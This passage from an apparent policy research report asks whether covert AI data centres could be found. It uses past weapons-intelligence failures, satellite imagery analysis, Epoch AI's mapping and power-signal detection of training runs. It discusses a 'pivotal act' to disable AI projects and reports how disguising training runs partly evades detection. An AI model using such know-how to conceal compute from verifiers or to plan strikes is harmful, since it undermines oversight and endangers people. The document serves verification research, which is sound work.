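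The coalition's own scoring during the war had looked much better than this. American analysts judged that bombing had destroyed 16 of the 21 sites then listed as nuclear, biological or chemical, or 76%. *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for the US Congress, gives reasons to distrust that figure. Different agencies sorted sites into categories inconsistently and, more importantly, the intelligence agencies had not identified all the facilities. An attacker needs to know what share of all sites has been destroyed, but during a war nobody knows how many there are. The CIA had suspected 34 chemical weapons sites, while UN inspectors had visited more than 60 by 1997 and were still working. Some places that inspectors visit turn out to be unrelated to weapons, so comparing these two numbers probably exaggerates how many sites the CIA had missed.

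### What the inspectors missed

Even inspectors with the right to go anywhere took years to understand Iraq's biological weapons programme. In October 1991 they reported conclusive evidence of military biological research but none that Iraq had used this research to make weapons. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War.

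Iraq had made much of the material at a plant called Al Hakam. The coalition did not know of the plant's role and had not bombed it. UN inspectors went there in 1991, and Iraq told them it was for making animal feed. They doubted this but could not disprove it, because the equipment suited both purposes. Trade records eventually undermined the story. Iraq had imported dozens of tonnes of the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and it could not account for much of it. Faced with the records, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The following month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then disclosed much more.

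Al Hakam is a better guide to covert AI projects than Tarmiya, because Tarmiya's purpose was hardly in dispute once inspectors had seen a calutron. At Al Hakam, inspectors were in the right building and could talk to the staff, but they still needed four years to prove what the plant had been for. They did so by comparing what Iraq had bought with what its declared activities could have used.

### The search for mobile missile launchers

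The coalition also searched for mobile targets. Iraq fired nearly ninety modified Scud ballistic missiles from truck-mounted launchers during the war, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. *Scud War, Round Two*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that prewar American estimates of Iraq's missile stock ranged from 400 to 1,000, and that Iraq had up to fifty Soviet-made launcher vehicles and dozens of its own. Satellites detected each launch. Aircraft patrolled the launch areas day and night, and special forces searched on the ground.

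Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers. US Air Force historians and analysts reviewed the claims after the war and could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. Most or all of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers on radar and infrared sensors. Crews on patrol saw a missile launch on 42 occasions, but they could find a target well enough to drop a bomb on only eight of them.

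The hunt probably helped, since Iraqi crews who feared attack had to hide more and fire less. Iraq launched about five missiles a day in the first ten days and fewer than two a day for most of the time after that. But the pilots' reports would have badly misled anyone who needed every launcher destroyed.

Data centres stay in place, so the comparison applies mainly to chips in storage, drives that hold weights, and people. Even with fixed sites, an attacker who relies on its own side's damage claims may wrongly believe it has destroyed its targets.

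### Iraq in 2003

Having missed an enormous Iraqi programme in 1991, American analysts were reluctant for the next twelve years to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had disarmed. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and searchers then found only scattered chemical munitions made before 1991.

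Charles Duelfer, who led the American search team, reported in 2004 that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons, and that it had given up its biological programme by about 1996. A presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons.

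The Robb–Silberman report traces how intelligence agencies mistook particular observations for evidence of programmes that did not exist. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes for rockets. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, although specialists at the Department of Energy pointed out that they were badly suited to that and matched the casing of a rocket Iraq already made. The claim that Iraq had biological laboratories on trucks came mostly from an Iraqi exile in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American intelligence officers had not questioned him themselves before the war.

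A third mistake came from how the agencies collected their evidence. During 2002, analysts saw tanker trucks more and more often at Iraqi ammunition depots. They associated this type of truck with moving chemical weapons, so they inferred that Iraq was moving its stocks. But the United States had greatly increased the number of satellite images it took of those depots that year, so analysts would have seen the trucks more often even if Iraq had changed nothing. The trucks also had ordinary uses, such as fire safety.

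The commission did not find that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, though it described a climate that discouraged doubt. It attributed the error more to analysts' assumption that Iraq still had the weapons. They took ambiguous evidence as confirmation and missing evidence as proof that Iraq was good at deception. In effect, they asked for proof that the weapons did not exist. Iraq could not have supplied it, because it had destroyed its stocks in secret without keeping adequate records. Duelfer also found that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still be armed.

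UN inspectors tested some of the intelligence before the invasion of Iraq. Between November 2002 and March 2003, they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found some empty chemical warheads and a missile that exceeded the permitted range, but no active programme to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, later said that they had found anything at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence agencies, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, American search teams worked from a list of 19 priority weapons sites. The Washington Post reported that by May 2003 they had searched all but two without finding such weapons.

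The tip-by-tip results in 2002–03 were so poor that the agencies could no longer tell real sites from innocent ones using the lower standard of evidence they had adopted after 1991. This weakens the case for lowering the standard, even though missing a bomb programme may be worse than suspecting one that isn't there. Duelfer's team needed over a year, full control of the country and custody of Iraq's leading scientists to establish that the programmes were gone.

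### An empty cavern and a medicine factory

In two smaller cases from 1998, American intelligence suspected a single site. The government negotiated a visit to one and fired missiles at the other.

In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had detected a huge underground construction project in North Korea, which some officials believed was for a secret nuclear reactor or a reprocessing plant. The site was at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from the Yongbyon complex. Either facility would have broken a 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium programme. C. Kenneth Quinones, in *North Korea’s Underground Construction*, argued that officials had leaked the story to influence policy. He had handled North Korea at the State Department, travelled widely in the country, and seen that it put all sorts of things underground. He recommended an inspection before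 anyone drew conclusions.

North Korea first said that the Geumchang-ri site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. It later settled for food aid and received 600,000 tons. In May 1999, fourteen Americans spent two days underground, measuring and filming the tunnels and crossing them repeatedly. They found that almost all the tunnels were still bare rock and saw no sign that North Korea had ever installed equipment, as James Rubin (1999) reported for the State Department in *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*. A second team found the same a year later, as Reeker (2000) announced in *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*.

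Analysts had been right about the tunnels but wrong about a reactor, and the visit could not establish what North Korea had intended. Rubin concluded only that the site did not violate the agreement "at present". According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999), he had already told reporters that construction had not reached the stage at which he would expect to see relevant equipment. North Korea had also known of American suspicions for nine months and could have changed its plans in that time. While Americans were negotiating over this cavern, North Korea was acquiring centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network, and that effort produced the enrichment hall it showed Siegfried Hecker in 2010.

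On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, in retaliation for al-Qaeda's bombing of two American embassies in East Africa. Officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to the production of nerve gas. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample an agent had collected near the factory. A laboratory had found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

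The factory was also one of Sudan's main suppliers of medicines, although officials said at first that it made none commercially. A Saudi businessman had bought it five months before the attack, apparently without the planners' knowledge. The United States froze his assets, then released them when he sued. A chemist hired by his lawyers found no trace of EMPTA in samples from the ruins. The United States opposed a UN investigation, and some of the officials responsible have continued to defend the decision to strike. Six years after the attack, the 9/11 Commission noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

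The United States could correct its mistake about Kumchang-ri because it inspected the site before acting, which took nine months and a large shipment of food. Someone trying to disable all AI projects at once could not inspect every doubtful site this way, because asking to visit would warn the owners.

### Iran since June 2025

The countries that bombed Iran in 2025 had much better information than the coalition had about Iraq in 1991. Iran had declared its enrichment plants, including the once-secret ones at Natanz and Fordow, and IAEA inspectors were visiting its nuclear facilities almost every day. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. Weapons normally use about 90%, but reaching 60% takes most of the enrichment work. By the IAEA's measure, this was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

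Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to a Reuters account in Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). This was a far better result than in Iraq in 1991. But a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where diplomats said Iran kept much of its most highly enriched uranium, appeared to have survived. The IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the 440.9 kilograms of that uranium was still intact.

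Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. In February 2026 the IAEA confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in the Isfahan tunnels, and said that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that the agency had also seen activity at Natanz and Fordow, but could not confirm "the nature and the purpose of the activities" without access. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February, and more nuclear facilities came under attack.

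By November 2026 the IAEA knew little more. In a report that month, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026), the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station. Two months earlier the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, for failing to meet its obligations. The agency also cannot verify the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry accused the board and director of failing in their duty because of their attitude to the attacks, and Iran has ruled out a return to regular monitoring under present conditions.

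There is also a fourth enrichment plant, which nobody at the IAEA has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan. Iran had said only that it was setting the plant up, so it may be an empty hall. An outsider could not have compiled a complete list of Iran's enrichment sites in November 2026, even though Iran had announced that this plant existed.

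The gaps in the IAEA's knowledge are only limited evidence of what intelligence agencies can find. American and Israeli agencies may know much more than the inspectors, and the head of the IAEA said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount of the uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. Some of the gaps also date from well before the bombing. In 2021 Iran stopped giving inspectors access to the workshops that make centrifuges, so the agency already had no reliable count of how many centrifuges Iran could install at a hidden site.

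Still, the strikes were far more effective against plants than against the uranium itself. A stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium weighs about 650 kilograms in the gas compound that centrifuges use, so one truck could carry it. Producing it took years of work in large buildings, but it survived the loss of those buildings. A trained model's weights would be even harder to account for because their owner can copy them, whereas the amount of uranium is fixed and inspectors could count it again if Iran let them in.

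### Searching again after an attack

Iran's withdrawal of access suggests that a strike can make whatever survives it harder to find. The longest-running dispute about this effect concerns Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israeli aircraft destroyed on 7 June 1981.

The traditional view is that the raid kept Iraq from building a bomb before the 1991 war. Defenders of this view can point out that Iraq had oil and no obvious need for nuclear power. The reactor was to run on uranium enriched to 93%, which Iraq could have diverted to a weapon. Iraq was also buying uranium ore concentrate, eventually about 250 tons. The concentrate could not fuel the reactor, but it could have produced plutonium if placed inside. After the raid Iraq never acquired a working reactor of that size, and ten years later it still had no bomb.

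In *Revisiting Osirak*, Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack on the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Despite gross inefficiency, this programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon by 1991. Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, is more sceptical that the attack achieved any useful delay. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, that outsiders would probably have noticed if Iraq had tried, and that the attack may have strengthened Saddam Hussein's commitment to getting a bomb.

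The disagreement is largely about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. The raid took away Saddam Hussein's quickest route to a weapon if he was already set on having one, but may have persuaded him to build one if he was still undecided. Nobody can test which is true, and the war with Iran gave him another strong reason to want a bomb.

It is clearer that the raid made Iraq's programme harder to find. Before it, Iraq's main hope of making material for a bomb was one large reactor, which French technicians were building and IAEA inspectors could visit. Afterwards, Iraq pursued three methods of enriching uranium in parallel, none of which needed a reactor. It spread the work over many sites and used concealment, decoys and hardened buildings to protect it from bombing. A raid can therefore delay a programme and also make it harder to find. An actor that plans to strike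 only once may care only about the delay, but anyone attempting a pivotal act would also have to find the programmes started in response.

Osirak may be unusual. Syria, as far as outsiders know, did not start again in secret after Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, notes that attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare, so there are few cases to compare. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that attacks may halt a programme temporarily, but that states with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying their efforts. By that reasoning, Syria, which depended on North Korean help, would be less likely to rebuild than Iraq or Iran. Large AI developers are more like Iraq and Iran because they have experienced staff.

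The brief also warns that an attack can force a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Something like this happened after Osirak. For most of the 1980s Western governments believed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was largely dormant, and when American planners drew up their list in January 1991, they could name only two nuclear sites.

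## What satellite images and public records show of data centres

Researchers outside government now combine commercial satellite images with public records to locate many large data centres and estimate the computing power inside. In the images, they study transformers, generators and cooling equipment. This equipment stands in the open around a typical AI data centre that uses as much electricity as Iraq's Tarmiya plant, whose power supply Iraq ran underground.

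### Recognising a data centre from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) is a guide by a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database. It focuses on hyperscale sites, which have a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. It uses electro-optical images, which record sunlight and look like photographs taken from above.

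How much an image shows depends on its resolution, the width of ground that each pixel represents. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, so a building of 100,000 square metres covers about 1,000 pixels. An analyst can see that somebody has cleared land and built something very large, but not what it is. At 50 centimetres, most outdoor equipment is recognisable. The smallest features worth counting, the fans on air-cooled chillers, are visible only at 30 centimetres or better. Planet Labs Germany, a satellite company, cites US Commerce Department data showing that commercial images at 30 centimetres were widely available by 2024.

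| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Usually the largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof | 10 m for the outline, 50 cm for detail | Warehouses have similar roofs, but with trucks and loading bays along the edges |
| Substation | Grey slab with transformers, steel frames and cables | 50 cm | In the Emirates and China it may be inside a building, and it may serve a neighbour |
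| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes beside the hall, without fans | 50 cm | They look much like containers |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | Many sites have none, because their power comes from elsewhere |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans on top | 50 cm | Other cooling equipment can look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with grids of small fans | 30 cm or better | Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors |

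No single feature proves that a building is an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation to tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, but a data centre that does ordinary cloud computing can have all three too. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and analysts may even struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings.

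Satellite images are most informative while a site is under construction, because a finished roof hides everything beneath it. Images of the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the builders planned. Once a site is running, little changes outside, and cars in the car park show only that staff are present.

### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation's first case study is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building it, announced the project in October 2024 and said it would have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. On 15 October, Khazna said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day confirms this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth.

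Khazna's next claim was wrong, or at least misleading. On 21 April 2025 it said that the "steel structures" were complete, but images from 3 April, late May and June show builders still working on the foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also said that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after the announcement, although most data centres take 18 to 30 months. By April it was giving December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the images much better.

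The earliest image of the Ajman site, from May 2024, would have given a searcher little evidence of a data centre. It shows two fenced yards with vehicles, building materials and some white storage units, and almost any construction project looks like that. The analyst could identify the beginnings of a data centre because Khazna announced the project five months after the image was taken.

In the second case study, of xAI's 200,000-GPU Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, images contradicted a permit. According to the study, xAI was eligible for permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra ones, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12.

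The analyst could also check an estimate of electricity supply at Colossus. Memphis's utility had published a satellite image that labelled an 8-megawatt substation and the site of a future 150-megawatt one. Later images show a third substation about as big as the second, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This matches the additional 150 megawatts that the utility expected to provide to xAI in late 2025. But the estimate relied on the utility's label for a similar substation at the same site, and nobody would publish such a label for a covert project.

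### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI tries to estimate how much computing each data centre can do. It looks for the site's exact address, then collects images and permits. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit application may include the number and power of the generators, the number of planned buildings, the owner's name and blueprints. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, though the largest AI sites increasingly have much less.

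The next step is to estimate power from cooling. Since that power ends up as heat, a site's cooling capacity indicates how much its computers can draw. Epoch AI gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

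Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of their cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts. The amount of water they can handle per minute, as listed in a permit, implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

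Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI says that it has not seen errors this large in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it knew the true capacity. Where it had some other figure to compare, such as one based on the number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. However, Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference figures, so the close match is weaker evidence of how the model would perform at an unfamiliar site.

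An analyst can also misidentify the equipment. When Epoch AI first studied Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre is even harder to assess because it has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it. Such a data centre can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. The group expects this design to become less practical as AI chips pack more power into the same space.

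Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence where it can. For the Stargate site in Abilene, it had six sources on power, based on direct reports, cooling equipment and chips. Their figures for each building's facility power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

The last step, estimating the number of chips from the power, relies on knowledge about the owner. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips are in a building, it looks at which ones the owner had probably received by the previous quarter. For example, it assumes a Google data centre operating in early 2026 contains a mixture of two recent generations of Google's own chips. To get the number of chips, it then divides the IT power by the power each chip and its supporting equipment need.

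Mistaking the type of chip can greatly change an estimate of a site's computing power. In Epoch AI's data of late November 2026, the largest site by power was Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. It had 818,000 H100e on 1,037 megawatts of IT power, while Abilene had about a million on 824 megawatts. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and an unknown owner would have about 79,000 H100e at New Carlisle's ratio of computing to power, or about 124,000 at Abilene's. Any error in the power estimate would add to this uncertainty.

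### The dispute over imagery

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to a study by the Federation of American Scientists, they held that the number of chips, the type of chip and the amount of power in use are all hard to determine from an image. The study accepts that no satellite can see a GPU through a roof, but argues that images can still verify what a company has built and support broad estimates of capacity.

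Newer work has partly answered Heim and Pilz on power. Epoch AI has shown that counting fans often gives a reasonable estimate of how much power a site could draw, though not of how much it is drawing at a given moment. It estimated about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, a range that includes the published figure of 300 but is too wide to be of much use without that figure.

Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about chips. Epoch AI estimates chip type from its records of who owns what, information that an image can't supply. Those records are good for a company such as Microsoft, but an analyst would have to guess the chip type at a site with a hidden owner.

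The two sides also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the Federation's study mainly supports using imagery to check known sites and describes it as "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch".

### How much of the world Epoch AI has mapped

Epoch AI launched its Frontier Data Centers Hub in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. Together they had about 2.5 million H100e, which Epoch AI put at about 15% of all the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia on 4 August 2026. By late November the hub had 96, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. (Counts differ between versions of the database, and one has 99.)

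Epoch AI, a small research organisation that uses mostly public sources, estimated on 3 December 2026 that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. That share had tripled in thirteen months. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centres that opened before 2024.

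The width of the interval is a bigger problem for anyone who needs a complete list, because after a year of mapping, Epoch AI cannot say whether it has covered less than a third of the world's capacity or more than three-quarters.

Most of the sites are in the United States, including 14 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make its coverage more balanced. Its database includes DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, which was the fifth-largest site by IT power in late November at 473 megawatts, and another DayOne site nearby at Kempas.

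China is the large gap in the public data. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps Epoch AI's data, counted three Chinese sites among 86 in September 2026. It attributes the low number to what people can verify from open sources, and cautions that the count does not show where companies are building. Some Chinese data centres are easy enough to recognise once an analyst knows the location. The Federation's study uses an image of Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei to show what a main hall looks like.

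### Finding a site that nobody has named

Epoch AI found some Amazon data centres in Mississippi after the New York Times reported that Amazon had sites there. Epoch's researchers knew that some were in Madison County, so they looked through images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had studied in Indiana. They did the last part of the search entirely from images, but they already knew which company, county and building design to look for.

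Epoch AI has also found data centres by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers noticed an Amazon site and a Microsoft site. A search for a covert project would be more like this, since nobody had pointed the researchers to those buildings. But they were already examining an area where a large technology company was building.

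Without a lead, the area to search is enormous. China is about 5,000 times the size of Madison County. Buying one set of images of the whole country would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometre, the lowest commercial price in the Federation's study. A major government could afford that, but would find it harder to work out what each large building is.

Software could do the first sorting, but the study describes automated detection of data centres as mostly conceptual so far. It would need many training images and would have to distinguish data centres reliably from other industrial buildings. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, 40 of which are AI data centres, and a program recognises 95% of the data centres and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. It would find 38 of the 40, but it would also flag about 1,000 buildings that are not data centres. People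 would then have to examine every flagged building, and they would have no reason to look at the two data centres the program missed.

Estimates differ widely on how small a data centre satellites can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, and might fail below that, a limit it takes from earlier work. The Federation's study warns that even hyperscale data centres may look too generic to find in images unless analysts already know where they are, and that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with none of the usual outdoor equipment. Neither publication reports a blind test in which analysts searched a region without leads and then compared their finds with a full list. Until someone runs such a test, 10 megawatts is better treated as an estimate of what satellites could detect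 in good conditions than as a size above which they find every site.

### Where the public record stops

Open mapping depends heavily on what institutions publish. In the United States, local governments put permits online, grid operators report large new customers, and companies promote their projects to investors. Epoch AI could use a report in which the developer gave the power capacity and number of GPUs for Abilene, and posts by Elon Musk for Colossus. Even in the United States, the records are uneven because state and local disclosure rules differ.

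A secretive state could withhold all of this without hiding any buildings. If an analyst had found the site, satellite images would still show when construction started, how large the halls were and what cooling equipment was outside. They would not show the owner, which Epoch AI uses to infer the type of chip, and they would reveal little about future expansion, for which Epoch AI relies mainly on permits. Expansion plans are uncertain even when public. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, but a year later it put the site at 1.1 million.

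Even a well-documented data centre can have an unknown user. Epoch AI's entry for Google's Omaha site lists 237 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100 chips, but marks the named user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

### What a state's own satellites add

Outside researchers can get old satellite images much more easily than new ones, and a recent sharp image can cost them several thousand dollars. Governments don't depend on commercial archives and can photograph a suspicious site repeatedly, which matters most in cloudy regions and during the months when a building is still open to view. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists remote sensing as a national technical means and points out that states can use it without permission. It suggests that an agreement not to interfere with such observation, like the one in the START nuclear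 treaties, would make it more effective.

States have other sensors too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists thermal imaging and methods governments already use to detect underground construction. Sharper images alone would add less than these, because commercial images can already show the fans on a chiller.

A state's more important advantage may be its sources of leads. Epoch AI usually needs a news story or a company announcement to know where to look, but an intelligence service can learn this from an intercepted message or an informant.

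Even with a lead and an image, a building's purpose can remain in doubt, as it did at al-Kibar. Proposals for AI treaties generally combine satellites with visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says satellite and aerial images should help find hidden data centres, especially when inspectors can visit suspect sites. It adds that its methods would struggle with well-secured data centres that are underwater or otherwise hidden. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections.

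When nobody can visit a site, claims about its purpose can become very speculative. The Financial Times has reported on a high-security military complex in southwest Beijing that covers about 1,500 acres and shows signs of underground construction. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suggests that the complex is probably a hardened command centre but could also conceal a data centre campus for developing AGI. His case for a data centre is mostly that the site is large, guarded and close to a lake that could provide cooling. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in what he calls a "preliminary, non-specialist review", but adds that a government committed to such a programme would try to conceal the evidence.

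That is true of every guarded site in China, so it gives no reason to suspect this one. American analysts made the same mistake about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. An image showing rows of chillers and a large new substation at the complex would make Webster's idea more plausible, though a command centre also needs power and cooling. If an image showed neither, that would be evidence against a large data centre on the surface, but much weaker evidence against one underground.

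## What power and heat calculations say can be detected

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat, because the signals that leave the building carry negligible energy. The heat must then escape as warm air, warm water or water vapour. A searcher can use simple physics to calculate the size of these flows and work out which instruments might detect them.

### How much power 100,000 chips draw

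Estimates of the power drawn by a cluster of 100,000 H100s differ mainly in which equipment they count. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 70 megawatts for the GPUs alone and about 150 with the rest of the servers and the network between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 130. Epoch AI's method, which also counts cooling, gives 166.

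Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that xAI's Colossus, at 300 megawatts in March 2025, needed as much electricity as 250,000 American households. At the same rate, a 150-megawatt load would equal that of the homes in a city of about 300,000 people, and it would be hard to overlook in a residential area.

The same load is less unusual in heavy industry. Melting a tonne of scrap steel in an electric arc furnace takes roughly 400 kilowatt-hours, so a furnace that melts 150 tonnes in 40 minutes draws about 90 megawatts. A steelworks with two such furnaces would at times use more power than the data centre. Some aircraft carriers could supply this load, since their reactors can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

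National electricity totals can't reveal a 150-megawatt load. China uses about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of more than 1,100 gigawatts, so such a load would be about one part in 7,600 of the total. A searcher has to look at individual substations and customers.

### What electricity records can show

A utility knows how much electricity each large customer uses and when, and the timing rules out many candidates. A data centre's demand is high and nearly flat from hour to hour, while a city's rises in the morning and evening and an arc furnace's jumps with every batch of steel.

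Many other customers also have flat loads, including aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The mines are especially hard to distinguish from AI data centres because they are also buildings full of computers. American officials have identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, and the largest use up to 500. Ordinary data centres add to the number of candidates. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and it probably missed many in China. A flat load of 150 megawatts would be a good reason to check satellite images of the customer's site, but most customers with such a load would have nothing to do with advanced AI.

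The utility also has to hand over its records. A utility in a country that is hiding a project won't do so willingly, and the state may control what goes into the records. Electricity records are therefore most useful to a government looking for private projects on its own territory.

More frequent power measurements might distinguish training from other work. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they all compute at the same time and then exchange results, which takes less power. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the whole site's demand rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on the site's incoming supply could detect this rhythm. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, because every step waits for the slowest GPU, and GPUs slow down when they overheat or develop faults. The paper used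 a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

In simulated five-minute recordings, the method recognised at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them. It wrongly flagged 1% of recordings in which the site was only answering users' requests. At that rate an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to combine many recordings. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, with one false alarm per thousand runs. In small experiments, the disguise roughly doubled the computing needed to train a model, and in the worst case more than tripled it.

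Nobody has yet shown that this works on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle would also trigger the alarm. More importantly for a search, the meter has to be at the site, outside the operator's control, and take at least two readings a second. Ordinary utility meters typically record a total about every 15 minutes, which would average out the rhythm. The method could help an inspector who already has access to a building, but not someone still trying to work out which building to suspect.

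### Power generated on site

A project that generates its own electricity won't appear in a utility's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites the US Navy's hundred or more reactors as evidence that a state could secretly generate tens or even hundreds of megawatts. Few states could do this with naval reactors, since only six operate nuclear-powered vessels.

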